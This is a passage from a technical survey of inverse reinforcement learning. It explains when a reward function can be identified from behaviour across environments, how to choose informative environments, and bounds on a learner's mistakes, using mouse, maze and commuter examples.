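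If both doors had stuck in the second environment, the equation for leaving C would have forced h(C) = h(A), and two environments would have been enough. More generally, when the agent can always stay where it is and γ does not change, each altered action gives one equation for h. To force h to be equal in all n states, the learner must therefore alter the effects of at least n − 1 actions, counting an action separately in each state. The grid of 16 cells needs at least 15 alterations, though the learner can make them all in one new environment.

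### Changing the agent's patience

The learner could also determine the rewards in C without changing a door, by watching the mouse under a different discount factor. Under the learned rewards, staying and leaving have equal value only when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, staying in C for ever has a value of −2 and leaving still has a value of −10, so a mouse with the learned rewards would almost always stay, while the real mouse would still leave half of the time. An experimenter cannot adjust a mouse's patience directly, but can get the same effect as lowering γ by ending the session with a fixed probability after each step.

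In their abstract, Cao and colleagues say that demonstrations under two discount factors are enough, but they prove this without further conditions only for a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. In general, the two problems must still be value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues found that this requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, if each action's transition table is subtracted from that of some fixed action and the results are stacked, the stack must have rank n − 1, as it does for the three rooms.

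Cao and colleagues tried the method on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the learner the agent's exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and started the search from six random points. The learned rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly each time, but they were wrong. When the learner also had the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

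A deadline can serve the same purpose as a change of patience. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with deadlines in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics. The learner must see how the agent's policy changes as the end approaches, know what the final state is worth to the agent, and assume that the other rewards do not change over time. By their theorem, sessions of three choices that start in C would determine all the rewards in the three rooms up to a constant. For instance, when one choice is left and no reward follows it, leaving C is worth 9 less than staying under the learned rewards, but the real mouse is indifferent between the two.

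### When no number of environments is enough

Some features of an environment are unaffected by what the agent does. For example, tomorrow's weather may depend on today's weather but not on which road a commuter takes. Rolland and colleagues call such a feature an exogenous variable and prove that, if there is one, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, even if the weather follows different patterns in each. The commuter gets the same amount of sunshine whichever road she takes, so her feelings about it never affect her choices.

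This ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can control the weather. A learner may therefore predict behaviour correctly without identifying the reward function, and Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when it can. The learner has watched the agent in two environments and wants to predict its policy in a third. If watching the agent there would rule out no further reward functions, every reward function that fits the first two environments gives the right policy in the third. Otherwise, at least one gives a wrong policy. After seeing the door out of A stick half of the time, the learner can predict what the mouse will do if that door sticks nine times in ten, but not what it will do if the door out of C sticks.

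Rolland and colleagues applied the test to a standard model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest. The firm's state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. The two environments differed in the standard deviation of the random shocks to productivity, which was 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The rank was 552, below the required 799. Yet any reward function that fits both environments also predicts how the firm invests when the standard deviation is 0.6, 15 times the larger value.

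### Changing the incentives

A learner that can change only incentives cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping if rewards can depend on actions in any way, as the motorway toll example showed. Amin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. The agent acts on the sum of the task reward R(s), which the learner sets, and the agent's own unknown reward θ(s), which lies between −1 and 1.

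The first theorem uses one specially built environment throughout. It has a reference state with reward 0, which the agent can never leave. In every other state, the agent can either stay or move to the reference state. If an optimal agent stays in s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if it leaves, the sum is at most 0. The learner can therefore run the same halving search as the omnipotent experimenter, changing the task reward R instead of the odds. It does not have to find the best and worst states first, so the number of tasks it needs does not depend on the number of states.

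Task rewards also fix the unit. Without them, doubling every θ(s) doesn't change what an optimal agent does. But if the task takes away 0.5 in some state, an agent that values the state at 0.3 leaves and one that values it at 0.6 stays. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner can then determine θ up to an additive constant. To separate two candidates θ and θ', the learner sets the task reward to −θ'. An agent with θ' then gets 0 everywhere and has no preference between states, whereas an agent with θ still prefers some states to others, unless θ and θ' differ by a constant. The learner can then build an environment that offers a choice between two such states. The values it learns are in the same unit as the task reward, so a learner that charges in pounds finds out what each state is worth in pounds, up to that constant, assuming that every pound matters equally to the agent.

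Amin and colleagues also ask what task rewards can reveal in an environment that the learner did not build and can't change. A policy determines how much discounted time the agent spends in each state, and the agent's total reward is the sum of the state rewards weighted by these times. If every policy spends the same discounted time in a state, no task reward can show how much the agent values it. For instance, the commuter reaches the office in the same number of steps by either road, so her choice of road can't reveal how much she values being there, whatever the tolls.

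The same is true of any weighted combination of states whose weighted total time is the same under every policy. Amin and colleagues therefore define a *spread* score, which measures how much this total varies between policies for the combination where it varies least. They prove that if the spread is above zero, a suitable sequence of tasks identifies the rewards. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose her more reward than some tolerance ε. The number of tasks grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The error bound is proportional to ε divided by the spread, so when the spread is small, the bound stays low only if the person notices and corrects very small losses.

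### Environments that differ too little

Changes to the dynamics can pass the rank test and still be too small to be useful. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two actions and two states, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state three quarters of the time, whichever action it takes. In the second, it lands there a quarter of the time, except that when it is already in the bad state, one of the actions raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β.

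The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But a learner that had the reward reversed, and believed the agent wanted to be in the bad state, would see little evidence of its mistake. The reversed reward fits the first environment perfectly, because the agent's choices there have no effect. If β is 0.01, γ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the agent in the second environment chooses the exceptional action 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 percent under the reversed one. The learner must see about 50,000 choices in the bad state for these two predictions to lie two standard errors apart. If β is 0.001, it must see about five million.

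A third environment exposes the error. In it, both actions in the bad state lead to the good state, where the agent chooses between staying and leaving. The agent leaves 34 percent of the time under the true reward and 64 percent of the time under the reversed reward.

Errors in the estimated dynamics can make the test unreliable. Even if two environments are identical, the learner's estimates of them will nearly always differ slightly, so the estimated table may have full rank when the true one does not. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the table's second smallest singular value, which measures how close the table is to having a lower rank. The true environments are certain to pass if this value exceeds the estimation error times √(2m) times the larger discount factor, where m is the number of actions. For the mouse, this threshold is 1.8 times the error.

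Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. Under given dynamics, the possible shapings form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions. The surfaces for any two environments both contain the constant reward functions, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The next smallest, called the second principal angle, measures how close the surfaces come to overlapping elsewhere. It is zero exactly when the environments fail the rank test, and in the example it shrinks in proportion to β.

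If the observed behaviour in both environments is within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then the policy computed from that reward, in any environment at all, loses at most

(constant) × ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

by the true reward, where θ₂ is the second principal angle. Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times as large. In practice the constant makes the bound almost useless as a guarantee. For a softmax agent with two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ at 0.9 and σ at 1, their formula puts it above 10¹⁶. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and say that these come from a worst-case analysis.

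The angle may still be a good way to compare pairs of environments. In a test on a grid, wind pushed the agent north in one environment and east in the other. As the wind got stronger, the angle grew and the learner recovered the rewards more accurately. The recovered rewards also transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action had another action's effect. Villin and colleagues use the same angles to construct sets of environments for testing their method of choosing environments.

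Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward function learned in only one environment transfers approximately to any environment whose *largest* principal angle with the first is small. This angle is small whenever the two dynamics are nearly the same. The learner therefore learns little from an environment that differs only slightly from the first, but for the same reason it can safely use its reward function there.

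### Assumptions in place of experiments

A learner that cannot vary the environment enough can assume something about the rewards instead. Economists often fix the reward of one action by convention, while the most common assumption in machine learning is that rewards depend only on the state. In the example of the three rooms, this second assumption makes one environment enough to determine the rewards, because it rules out the learned rewards of −1 for staying in C and −10 for leaving it.

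Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which the assumption is enough, which is the same rank condition as for two discount factors. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. When each action has only one possible outcome, the learner can identify the rewards if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. In the commuter's case, the motorway and the river road are linked, but the office is linked to neither, so the learner cannot identify the rewards.

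The assumption may be false, and the learner will not always find out. Suppose the mouse leaves A and B half of the time, but leaves C only a quarter of the time. If rewards depend only on the room, C must give about 0.53 more reward per step than A or B. But the mouse may not care which room it is in and may instead dislike a sharp sill in the doorway out of C, with a penalty of 4.75 for each crossing. Both explanations fit its behaviour exactly. If the learner moves the passage out of A so that it leads to C, a mouse that prefers C will go there from A 62 percent of the time, while a mouse that only dislikes the sill will go 18 percent of the time.

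Cao and colleagues also show how to check whether any state-only reward fits the observed policy. For rooms A and B, the odds of leaving A times the odds of leaving B must equal 1, since a mouse that prefers A to B will often leave B and seldom leave A. A mouse that disliked both doorways would leave each room less than half of the time, so the product would be below 1 and the learner would see that the state-only assumption was false. The check does not cover the doorway out of C, because no door leads back.

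Another common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues used three for their model firm: its sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The learner could then recover the weights exactly from the two environments that had not been enough before. But if the manager also enjoyed running a big firm, in proportion to its capital, the learner would include this pleasure in the weight on capital, which in the model represents the resale value of the firm's machines. The learner's predictions would stay correct only until the resale price changed.

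A learner may also prefer sparse rewards, with as many zeros as possible, much as Ng and Russell's rule favours few and small rewards. Suppose the mouse gets 1 for each step it stays in C and 0 otherwise. It would behave in exactly the same way in both original environments if it instead got −10 for leaving C and 0 otherwise. The two explanations are equally sparse, since each has one nonzero reward. A penalty on large rewards would favour the first, even if the second is the mouse's true reward.

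Assuming that the table of rewards has low rank would not help. The table has a row for each room and a column for each action, and low rank means that a few underlying factors generate all its entries. In both explanations, only the row for C has nonzero entries, so both tables have rank 1. The learner could tell the two explanations apart by making the door out of C stick.

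## Choosing a few environments when each observation is costly

A learner can use the rank conditions to check whether a set of environments can identify the reward function, but not to decide which environment to try first. It may have a hundred environments to choose from and be limited to 20 observations. Amin and Singh call such a learner a restricted experimenter. Its set of environments is fixed, and it can never learn more than it would by trying them all.

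### Ruling out as many reward functions as possible

Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the consistent set. Each experiment adds inequalities and removes every reward function that violates any of them. If the learner starts from a finite list of candidates, the volume is the number of candidates left.

Before an experiment, the learner doesn't know how the agent will behave, so it can't know how much the result will rule out. Amin and Singh's greedy rule assumes the worst. For each environment on the menu, the learner considers every policy that the agent might follow there and finds the one that would rule out the least. It then picks the environment where this worst case rules out the most:

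next environment = the E that maximises min over π of [volume that seeing π in E would remove]

Suppose 1,000 candidates are left. In maze A, half of them make the agent turn left and half make it turn right, so either turn rules out 500. In maze B, 900 of them make it turn left and 100 make it turn right. Seeing a right turn there would rule out 900 candidates, but a left turn would rule out only 100. The learner picks maze A because it rules out more candidates in the worst case.

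The more the learner already knows, the less a given result can add. If a result in maze C would exclude 300 of the 1,000 candidates, but the experiment in maze A has already excluded 200 of those 300, maze C excludes only 100 more. These diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodularity*, make the greedy rule nearly as good as planning ahead.

Let OPT_n be the volume that the best possible strategy is sure to remove with n experiments. At any point, some environment on the menu is sure to remove at least 1/n of the gap between what the greedy learner has removed and OPT_n. If every environment could fall short of that, then by diminishing returns n of them could not be sure to close the gap, which contradicts the definition of OPT_n. Each greedy experiment therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap. If V is the volume at the start, the gap is at most ε after

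B = n ln(V/ε)

experiments. To come within one percent of V of the best strategy with five experiments, the greedy learner needs at most 24.

The theorem compares the greedy learner with the best result possible using the available environments, and even that result may be far from the true reward. If the same wall closes off one corner in every available maze, no strategy can find out the reward in that corner, so a greedy learner can meet the theorem's guarantee without learning it.

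Volume is also an imprecise measure of accuracy. For a maze with 100 cells, a reward function is a point in 100 dimensions. Narrowing the range of every cell's reward by only 4.5 percent removes 99 percent of the volume, because 0.955^100 is about 0.01. To halve the range in every cell, the learner must cut the volume by a factor of 2^100. With ε that small, the theorem allows the greedy learner about 69 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

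### The maze test

Amin and Singh tried the rule on the 10-by-10 grids, where one cell was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Learning from a single maze had left an error of more than 5 on these grids. The simulated agent was optimal, and the learner saw its whole policy in every maze.

The exact greedy choice is too hard to compute, so in each round the learner drew ten random mazes and used 1,000 reward functions from the consistent set to estimate how much of that set each maze would rule out. Two other learners used random mazes without choosing among them. One placed each wall with probability one half, and the other varied the density of walls by row and column.

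Over 20 simulations, the greedy learner's largest error in any cell averaged 0.27 after 25 rounds. The better of the two random learners still had an error of 0.97 at that point, a level the greedy learner had reached after 16 rounds.

A learner that found the cell worth 10 and assigned 0 to all the others would have an error of exactly 1, so the random learner did little better than that on average. With an error of 0.27, a learner can tell the cells worth 1 from the cells worth nothing. The greedy learner drew its candidates from the same distribution as the second random learner, so its advantage over that learner came entirely from choosing one maze from every ten candidates.

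Many reward functions still fitted the behaviour at the end, and all three learners chose among them with a version of Ng and Russell's rule, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. This helped because the true reward was zero in 94 of the 100 cells. The rule would have been a worse guide for an agent that cared a little about every cell.

### Choosing the environment where a mistake would cost most

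Some uncertainty about rewards makes no difference to what anyone should do. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore look at the expected loss from acting on the learned reward. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, updates it after every demonstration, and searches for the dynamics T that maximise

min over π of E_R[V*_{R,T} − V^π_{R,T}]

Here V*_{R,T} is the best possible total reward under T if the reward function were R, and V^π_{R,T} is what the policy π would get. The minimum picks out the policy that loses least on average, given the learner's current beliefs. The learner asks for a demonstration in an environment where even this policy is expected to lose a lot.

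Suppose a mouse values a piece of cheese at 1 and a sunflower seed at either 0 or 2, with equal probability. In a maze where it can reach only one of them, no policy loses anything. In a maze where it has to choose, any policy is wrong half of the time and loses 1 when it is wrong. The expected loss is therefore 0.5, and the learner picks this maze. If the seed were worth either 0 or 0.8, the mouse should take the cheese either way, so the expected loss would be zero and the learner would not use a demonstration to find out the seed's value.

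This saves effort, but it is safe only if the menu covers every environment where someone will use the reward. In a later maze with two seeds on one side and one piece of cheese on the other, the best route would depend on whether a seed is worth 0 or 0.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the expected loss is zero throughout the menu, the average of the remaining reward functions leads to optimal behaviour in every environment on it, but the result does not extend to other environments.

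Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested their method in a small maze with three goals worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Three random mazes were not enough either, although the random mazes they show are meant only as illustrations.

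For harder tasks, the researchers used neural networks. To keep potential shaping out of the reward, their method fits one reward function for all the environments and a separate shaping function for each. The tasks were a continuous maze and three simulated bodies called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The researchers made 20 variants of each task by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the body's proportions. Every learner got 50 demonstrations. One learner chose which variants to see them in (ten for the maze, five for each body), another saw them in the same number of randomly chosen variants, and a third saw all 50 in the original environment.

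The table gives scores, with standard errors, for ten further variants without demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the demonstrator and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Chosen variants | Random variants | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

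Learning from several environments helped in most cases. The evidence that choosing them helps is weaker. Random variants did slightly better on two of the four tasks, and no difference between chosen and random variants was large compared with the errors. On Swimmer, behavioural cloning scored 130 and beat every method that learned a reward. The same movements worked in all the variants, so a learner didn't need to know their purpose.

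In the continuous maze, more demonstrations did not make up for a lack of variety in the environments. The learner that stayed in one environment hardly improved as the number of demonstrations grew, while the learner that chose its environments improved steadily and levelled off at about 65 after 25 demonstrations. The demonstrators in these experiments were simulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues write of a human expert but describe no human participants.

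### Measuring the information in each environment

Neither of these methods has a bound on how many demonstrations a learner needs before its learned reward transfers. Villin and colleagues prove one for softmax agents, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that every demonstration lasts H steps, and that the learner knows the noise σ.

For each dynamics P on the menu they define an *information matrix* I_P. Take any direction v in which the learner's weights might be wrong. The number vᵀI_P v measures how strongly the agent's behaviour under P would respond to a change of the weights in that direction, and the larger it is, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to correct the error. If the agent makes only one choice, between outcomes with features φ₁ and φ₂, and picks the first with probability p, the matrix is

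I_P = (1/σ) p(1 − p)(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

Only the difference between the features appears, because the choice depends only on which outcome is worth more and by how much. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent is equally likely to choose either outcome. A mouse that takes each outcome half of the time gives the learner about 25 times as much information per choice as one that takes the same outcome 99% of the time.

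How informative an environment is therefore depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. This is why the method has two phases. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the menu in turn (a *round-robin*) until it has a rough estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it adds up the information matrices of all the rounds so far into I_total and computes for each environment

g(P) = max over v of (vᵀI_P v)/(vᵀI_total v)

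using its current estimate. This is the information that one more round under P would add, relative to what the learner already has, in the direction where the ratio is greatest. It then asks for demonstrations in the environment with the largest g(P).

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, g(P) also limits the loss from using the learned reward under P. This loss is at most g(P) times a term that is the same for every environment on the menu. So the learner gets its next demonstration in the environment where its reward might otherwise do worst.

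Suppose nine of ten mazes offer the mouse a choice between cheese and a seed, and the tenth offers a choice between water and a running wheel. The mouse is close to undecided in all of them, so each demonstration gives one unit of information about one of the two comparisons. After one demonstration in each maze, the learner has nine units about the food and one about the water and the wheel. The gain from another demonstration is then 1/9 in the first nine mazes and 1 in the tenth. The learner therefore uses the tenth maze for the next eight demonstrations, and has nine units about each comparison after 18 in total. If it had kept taking the mazes in turn, it would have needed 90 demonstrations to get nine units about the water and the wheel.

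### What the theorem promises

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in every environment on the menu is at most of the order of

d* d_U/(nm)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the menu as a whole can identify, and d* is a related number that also allows for noise and for chance in the dynamics. Twice as many demonstrations roughly halve the bound. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations, but near the optimum the loss depends on the square of that error.

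The number of environments on the menu affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the environments, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U, the number of identifiable directions in the reward. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage over cycling only when there are more environments than identifiable directions.

For environments outside the menu, Villin and colleagues add a second error term, which depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to parts of the reward that no environment on the menu can identify. More demonstrations do not reduce this error, which only a better menu could remove. If the mouse later has to choose between cheese and water, more demonstrations in the ten mazes won't help, because none of the mazes connects the food with the water or the wheel.

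The proof requires a very long warm-up, during which the learner takes environments in turn. With one ten-step demonstration per round, ten identifiable directions, σ = 1, feature vectors no longer than 1 and deterministic dynamics, the paper's formula requires at least two million warm-up rounds for the bound to hold with 95 percent probability. Villin and colleagues call the requirement conservative, and in their tests they set the warm-up to a third of the budget or left it out.

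### How many demonstrations it saved

In all of these tests, a program produced the demonstrations by following exactly the softmax policy that the learner assumed, including the amount of noise. In the first set of tests, the learner chose from a menu of ten random dynamics with 20 states and five actions, and saw 100 demonstrations one at a time. The dynamics differed from one another more on some menus than on others.

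Choosing among the ten environments gave no advantage when they all left the same ambiguity about the reward. When they all differed from one another by about the same amount, the learner sampled them almost equally, much as a round-robin would. Choosing helped most when some environments had similar dynamics and others had very different ones. The learner then concentrated on the environments that resembled the rest and on the most isolated one.

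The table shows how well the rewards transferred to 1,000 new dynamics. Each number is the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Even menu | Uneven menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
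| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Compared with a round-robin, active choice without a warm-up cut the worst loss by about a third on the uneven menu and by less than a tenth on the even one. The theorem doesn't explain either gain, because there were ten environments and a reward over 20 states and five actions probably has more identifiable directions than that. On the uneven menu, copying the behaviour from one environment did nearly as well as learning a reward from all ten in turn.

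The largest saving came from a menu of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals, each worth some amount between 0 and 1. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as the round-robin did after 100. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that achieved the fivefold saving. The result also suggests that the long warm-up is a weakness of the proof rather than the method.

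The learner often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. A softmax agent takes every action equally often in such a maze, so the learner can conclude that all the cells within reach have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information, which would be right for a perfectly optimal agent, since any policy is optimal under a constant reward. How useful these mazes are depends on the behavioural model, since a person who cannot reach the goal may well give up or look for a gap in the wall.

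### A teacher who already knows the reward

Larian and colleagues come close to answering how few environments could be enough if someone chose them perfectly. In their set-up, a teacher, rather than the learner, chooses the environments and the feedback. The teacher knows the true reward, and the learner has to infer it from what the teacher provides.

The teacher first lists every inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, until it has covered the whole list. After that, it chooses individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops in the same way. As in Amin and Singh's method, greedy choice works well because of diminishing returns, since covering an inequality a second time adds nothing.

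One environment can make another redundant. Larian and colleagues show two small grids with the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second do not fit in the first. A teacher who uses the first grid therefore rules out no further rewards by adding the second.

They tested the method on 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells and on 50 mazes with lava, holding back a fifth of each for evaluation. The teacher was a program with access to the true weights, so no human gave demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, the method needed an average of 4.3 grids, and the learned reward led to optimal behaviour in all the held-back grids. In the lava mazes it needed 5.5 environments and came close to optimal. A teacher that picked its demonstrations at random, with the same budget, used slightly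 more environments (5.2 and 7.1) and got clearly worse results, so which environments the learner saw mattered more than how many.

Emergency stops required a greater variety of environments. Each stop shows only that a person would rather stop than continue along one particular path, and in the lava mazes the teacher needed 12 environments to cover all the inequalities.

A learner that doesn't know the reward can't use this method, because it can't predict which inequalities the feedback will produce. The results show what a few well-chosen environments can do, but not how a learner could find them.

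### What a change of environment costs

Villin and colleagues count demonstrations but not changes to the environment. They write that this setting is natural whenever rearranging the environment is easy compared with collecting a demonstration. A programmer can alter the road conditions in a driving simulator in seconds, but someone still has to drive. In physical laboratories the premise is plausible but depends on the change. Moving an object takes a moment, whereas changing its mass may mean making a new one. The paper supports the premise with examples, not measurements of the effort involved, and in its own tests changing the environment took no effort.

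Larian and colleagues reverse these priorities. Their teacher first minimises the number of environments and only then the amount of feedback. The two orderings can lead to quite different plans. In the ten-maze example, two mazes and 18 demonstrations would have been enough. The active learner also uses 18 demonstrations, but its warm-up covers all ten mazes, even though it could have worked out beforehand that nine of them offer the same comparison.

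The theorem does allow the learner to change the environment less often when changes are expensive. Its bound depends on the total number of demonstrations, and the learner can take up to d*H²/σ of them per round without loss, which is 1,000 in the example with ten-step demonstrations. The learner can also choose all its environments before it has seen any behaviour, by starting from a reward of zero everywhere, so a laboratory can plan its changes in a convenient order. But the main tests took a single demonstration per round, so they don't show how much of the fivefold saving would remain with larger batches. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests on simulated bodies, the learner took ten demonstrations in each of five environments, which is probably closer to how a laboratory would work.

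Each change to the environment also takes up time while the demonstrator gets used to it. All of these methods assume that the agent behaves according to the model from its first step in a new environment. Suppose a driver needs five practice runs after every change. Twenty demonstrations in 20 settings then take 120 runs, while 20 demonstrations in four settings take 40. A learner that counts only demonstrations would rate the two plans equally.

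Outside laboratories and simulators, the premise often fails because changing the environment costs more than observing behaviour in it. A city that rebuilds a junction, for example, pays far more for construction than for recording the traffic afterwards. It can record thousands of demonstrations for almost nothing, but only in the few road layouts it can afford to build.

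## Learning from situations the learner did not choose

Many learners cannot choose their next environment. A household robot has to do whatever chores come up, and an economist has to work with whatever records exist. Amin and colleagues study the robot's case in the second half of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner controls neither the dynamics nor the task reward of any task, and the tasks may be the worst possible for it.

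The learner knows the task but not the person's own reward θ. As when it chose the task rewards itself, it proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose her more reward than a tolerance ε. Each proposal she corrects counts as a mistake.

Under these rules, no learner is guaranteed to identify θ, because nature may set the same task every day and so give the learner only one environment. In that case the learner doesn't need θ, because it can keep copying the first demonstration. The learner is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, but it then learns something new from the correction. Amin and colleagues therefore ask how many mistakes the learner can make in total, however many tasks it faces.

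### How each mistake narrows the possibilities

Suppose a self-driving car does not know how much its passenger likes or dislikes a busy road. Her reward θ for the road lies between −1 and 1. The busy road also carries a task reward for the time it saves, which varies from day to day, and the quiet road is worth 0. The car acts as if θ were in the middle of the range that is left. If the true value is −0.6 and ε is 0.01, the first four days might go as follows:

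| Task reward | Car's estimate of θ | Road taken | Passenger's loss | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | busy | 0.3 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | quiet | none | −1 to 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.5 | busy | 0.05 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.75 | quiet | 0.1 | −0.75 to −0.5 |

Each mistake shows whether the car's estimate was too high (it wrongly took the busy road) or too low (it wrongly avoided the road), and so halves the range. After seven mistakes, the estimate is within 0.008 of the true value, and the car's choices can never again leave her more than 0.01 worse off.

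With d unknown rewards, the range becomes a region in d dimensions. The learner keeps track of it as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and acts on the reward function c at its centre. Let x list the discounted time that the learner's policy spends in each state, and let x* do the same for the policy that the person demonstrates. After a mistake, the learner knows two things:

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

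The first line holds because her policy is better for her by more than ε. The second holds because the learner's policy looked at least as good under c. Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward R and leaves

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

This puts θ on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest possible ellipsoid around what is left. The new ellipsoid takes back some of the discarded half, so the volume shrinks by less than half. It is sure to shrink by a factor of at least e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is only about 3 percent when d is 15. But a cut never removes a reward function whose values are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink for ever. Amin and colleagues conclude that

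number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

or O(d² log(d/ε)) for short. In a grid of 16 cells, one cell can serve as the zero point, which leaves 15 unknown rewards. With ε at 0.01, the bound is then about 3,500 mistakes. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, d is the number of features, however many states there are.

The omnipotent experimenter needed only 15 environments for a grid of this size. Some of the difference is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues have nature test one state at a time, setting the task reward so that both options look equally good given everything the learner knows. Any learner then chooses wrongly about half the time. After going through all the states, nature starts again with ranges half as wide. This forces on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, or about 40 for the grid. A learner that chooses its own tasks avoids this by testing all the states at once.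 The two theorems leave open whether the best learner would make closer to 40 mistakes or closer to 3,500.

### Corrections from single demonstrations

In a more realistic version, the person watches a single run and objects when the learner takes an action whose long-run value is more than ε below that of the best action. She then takes over and demonstrates for a fixed number of steps, which is 71 when γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01.

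Amin and colleagues have the human take over in the state where the learner went wrong. If she started again from the beginning, she might never reach that state, and her run might collect less reward than the learner's, because some errors only come up in runs that have otherwise gone well.

A single run depends partly on luck, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before it makes each cut. The bound on mistakes now grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. For the grid of 16 cells, halving ε added about 330 mistakes to the earlier bound, but it roughly quadruples this one.

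### When one mistake is too many

These bounds limit the number of mistakes, but not their size or timing. A mistake that causes a loss of 0.02 counts the same as one that kills a passenger. A robot that has done 10,000 chores without a correction may have had only familiar chores, and may still mix bleach with the wrong cleaner the first time it has to use bleach.

If the person checks each policy before the learner carries it out, she loses only the time it takes to correct a catastrophic proposal. She can do this in the version with full policies, where the learner proposes and she evaluates, provided she can spot the disaster in the plan. In the version with single runs, she objects to actions that the learner has already taken. The bound then limits how often the learner can do something fatal, which is not enough if even one fatal action is unacceptable.

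Amin and colleagues also suggest that a suboptimal policy may not count as a mistake if the person does not realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable for a badly parked car, but much less reasonable for a medicine whose side effects appear ten years later.

Including catastrophes in the reward scale also makes ordinary differences tiny. If a fatal crash has a reward of −1, good and bad parking may differ by only a millionth, and the learner will neglect parking unless ε is that small. This raises the bound for the grid from 3,500 mistakes to about 7,900 with full policies. With single runs, the bound includes a factor of 1/ε², which is then a trillion. A bound on the number of mistakes is therefore enough only if the person can tolerate each mistake or can reliably catch the worst ones before they happen.

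### Records and the anchor action

Economists who work with records may not even receive corrections. In 1987, John Rust studied how a decision-maker chooses when to replace bus engines. His method starts with a reward formula that has a few unknown parameters, computes the best policy for one setting of the parameters, compares it with the recorded choices, and adjusts the parameters until the two match as well as possible. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that economists can infer how much better one action is than another from the observed frequencies of the actions, so they don't have to solve the whole problem again for every trial setting.

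Potential shaping leaves one free number per state. Economists usually fix these numbers with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they assume they know. For bus engines, the anchor could be replacement, if the economist already knew what a new engine costs. Kang sets out Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 proof that an anchor action is enough to determine all the other rewards. With noise σ = 1 and a₀ for the anchor, it has three steps:

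1. Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = ln π(a|s) − ln π(a₀|s)
2. V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s') | s,a₀] − ln π(a₀|s)
3. r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s') | s,a]

The first step is Hotz and Miller's shortcut. In the second step, V is the only unknown in the equation, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The third step subtracts the value of the future from the value of each action, leaving that action's immediate reward.

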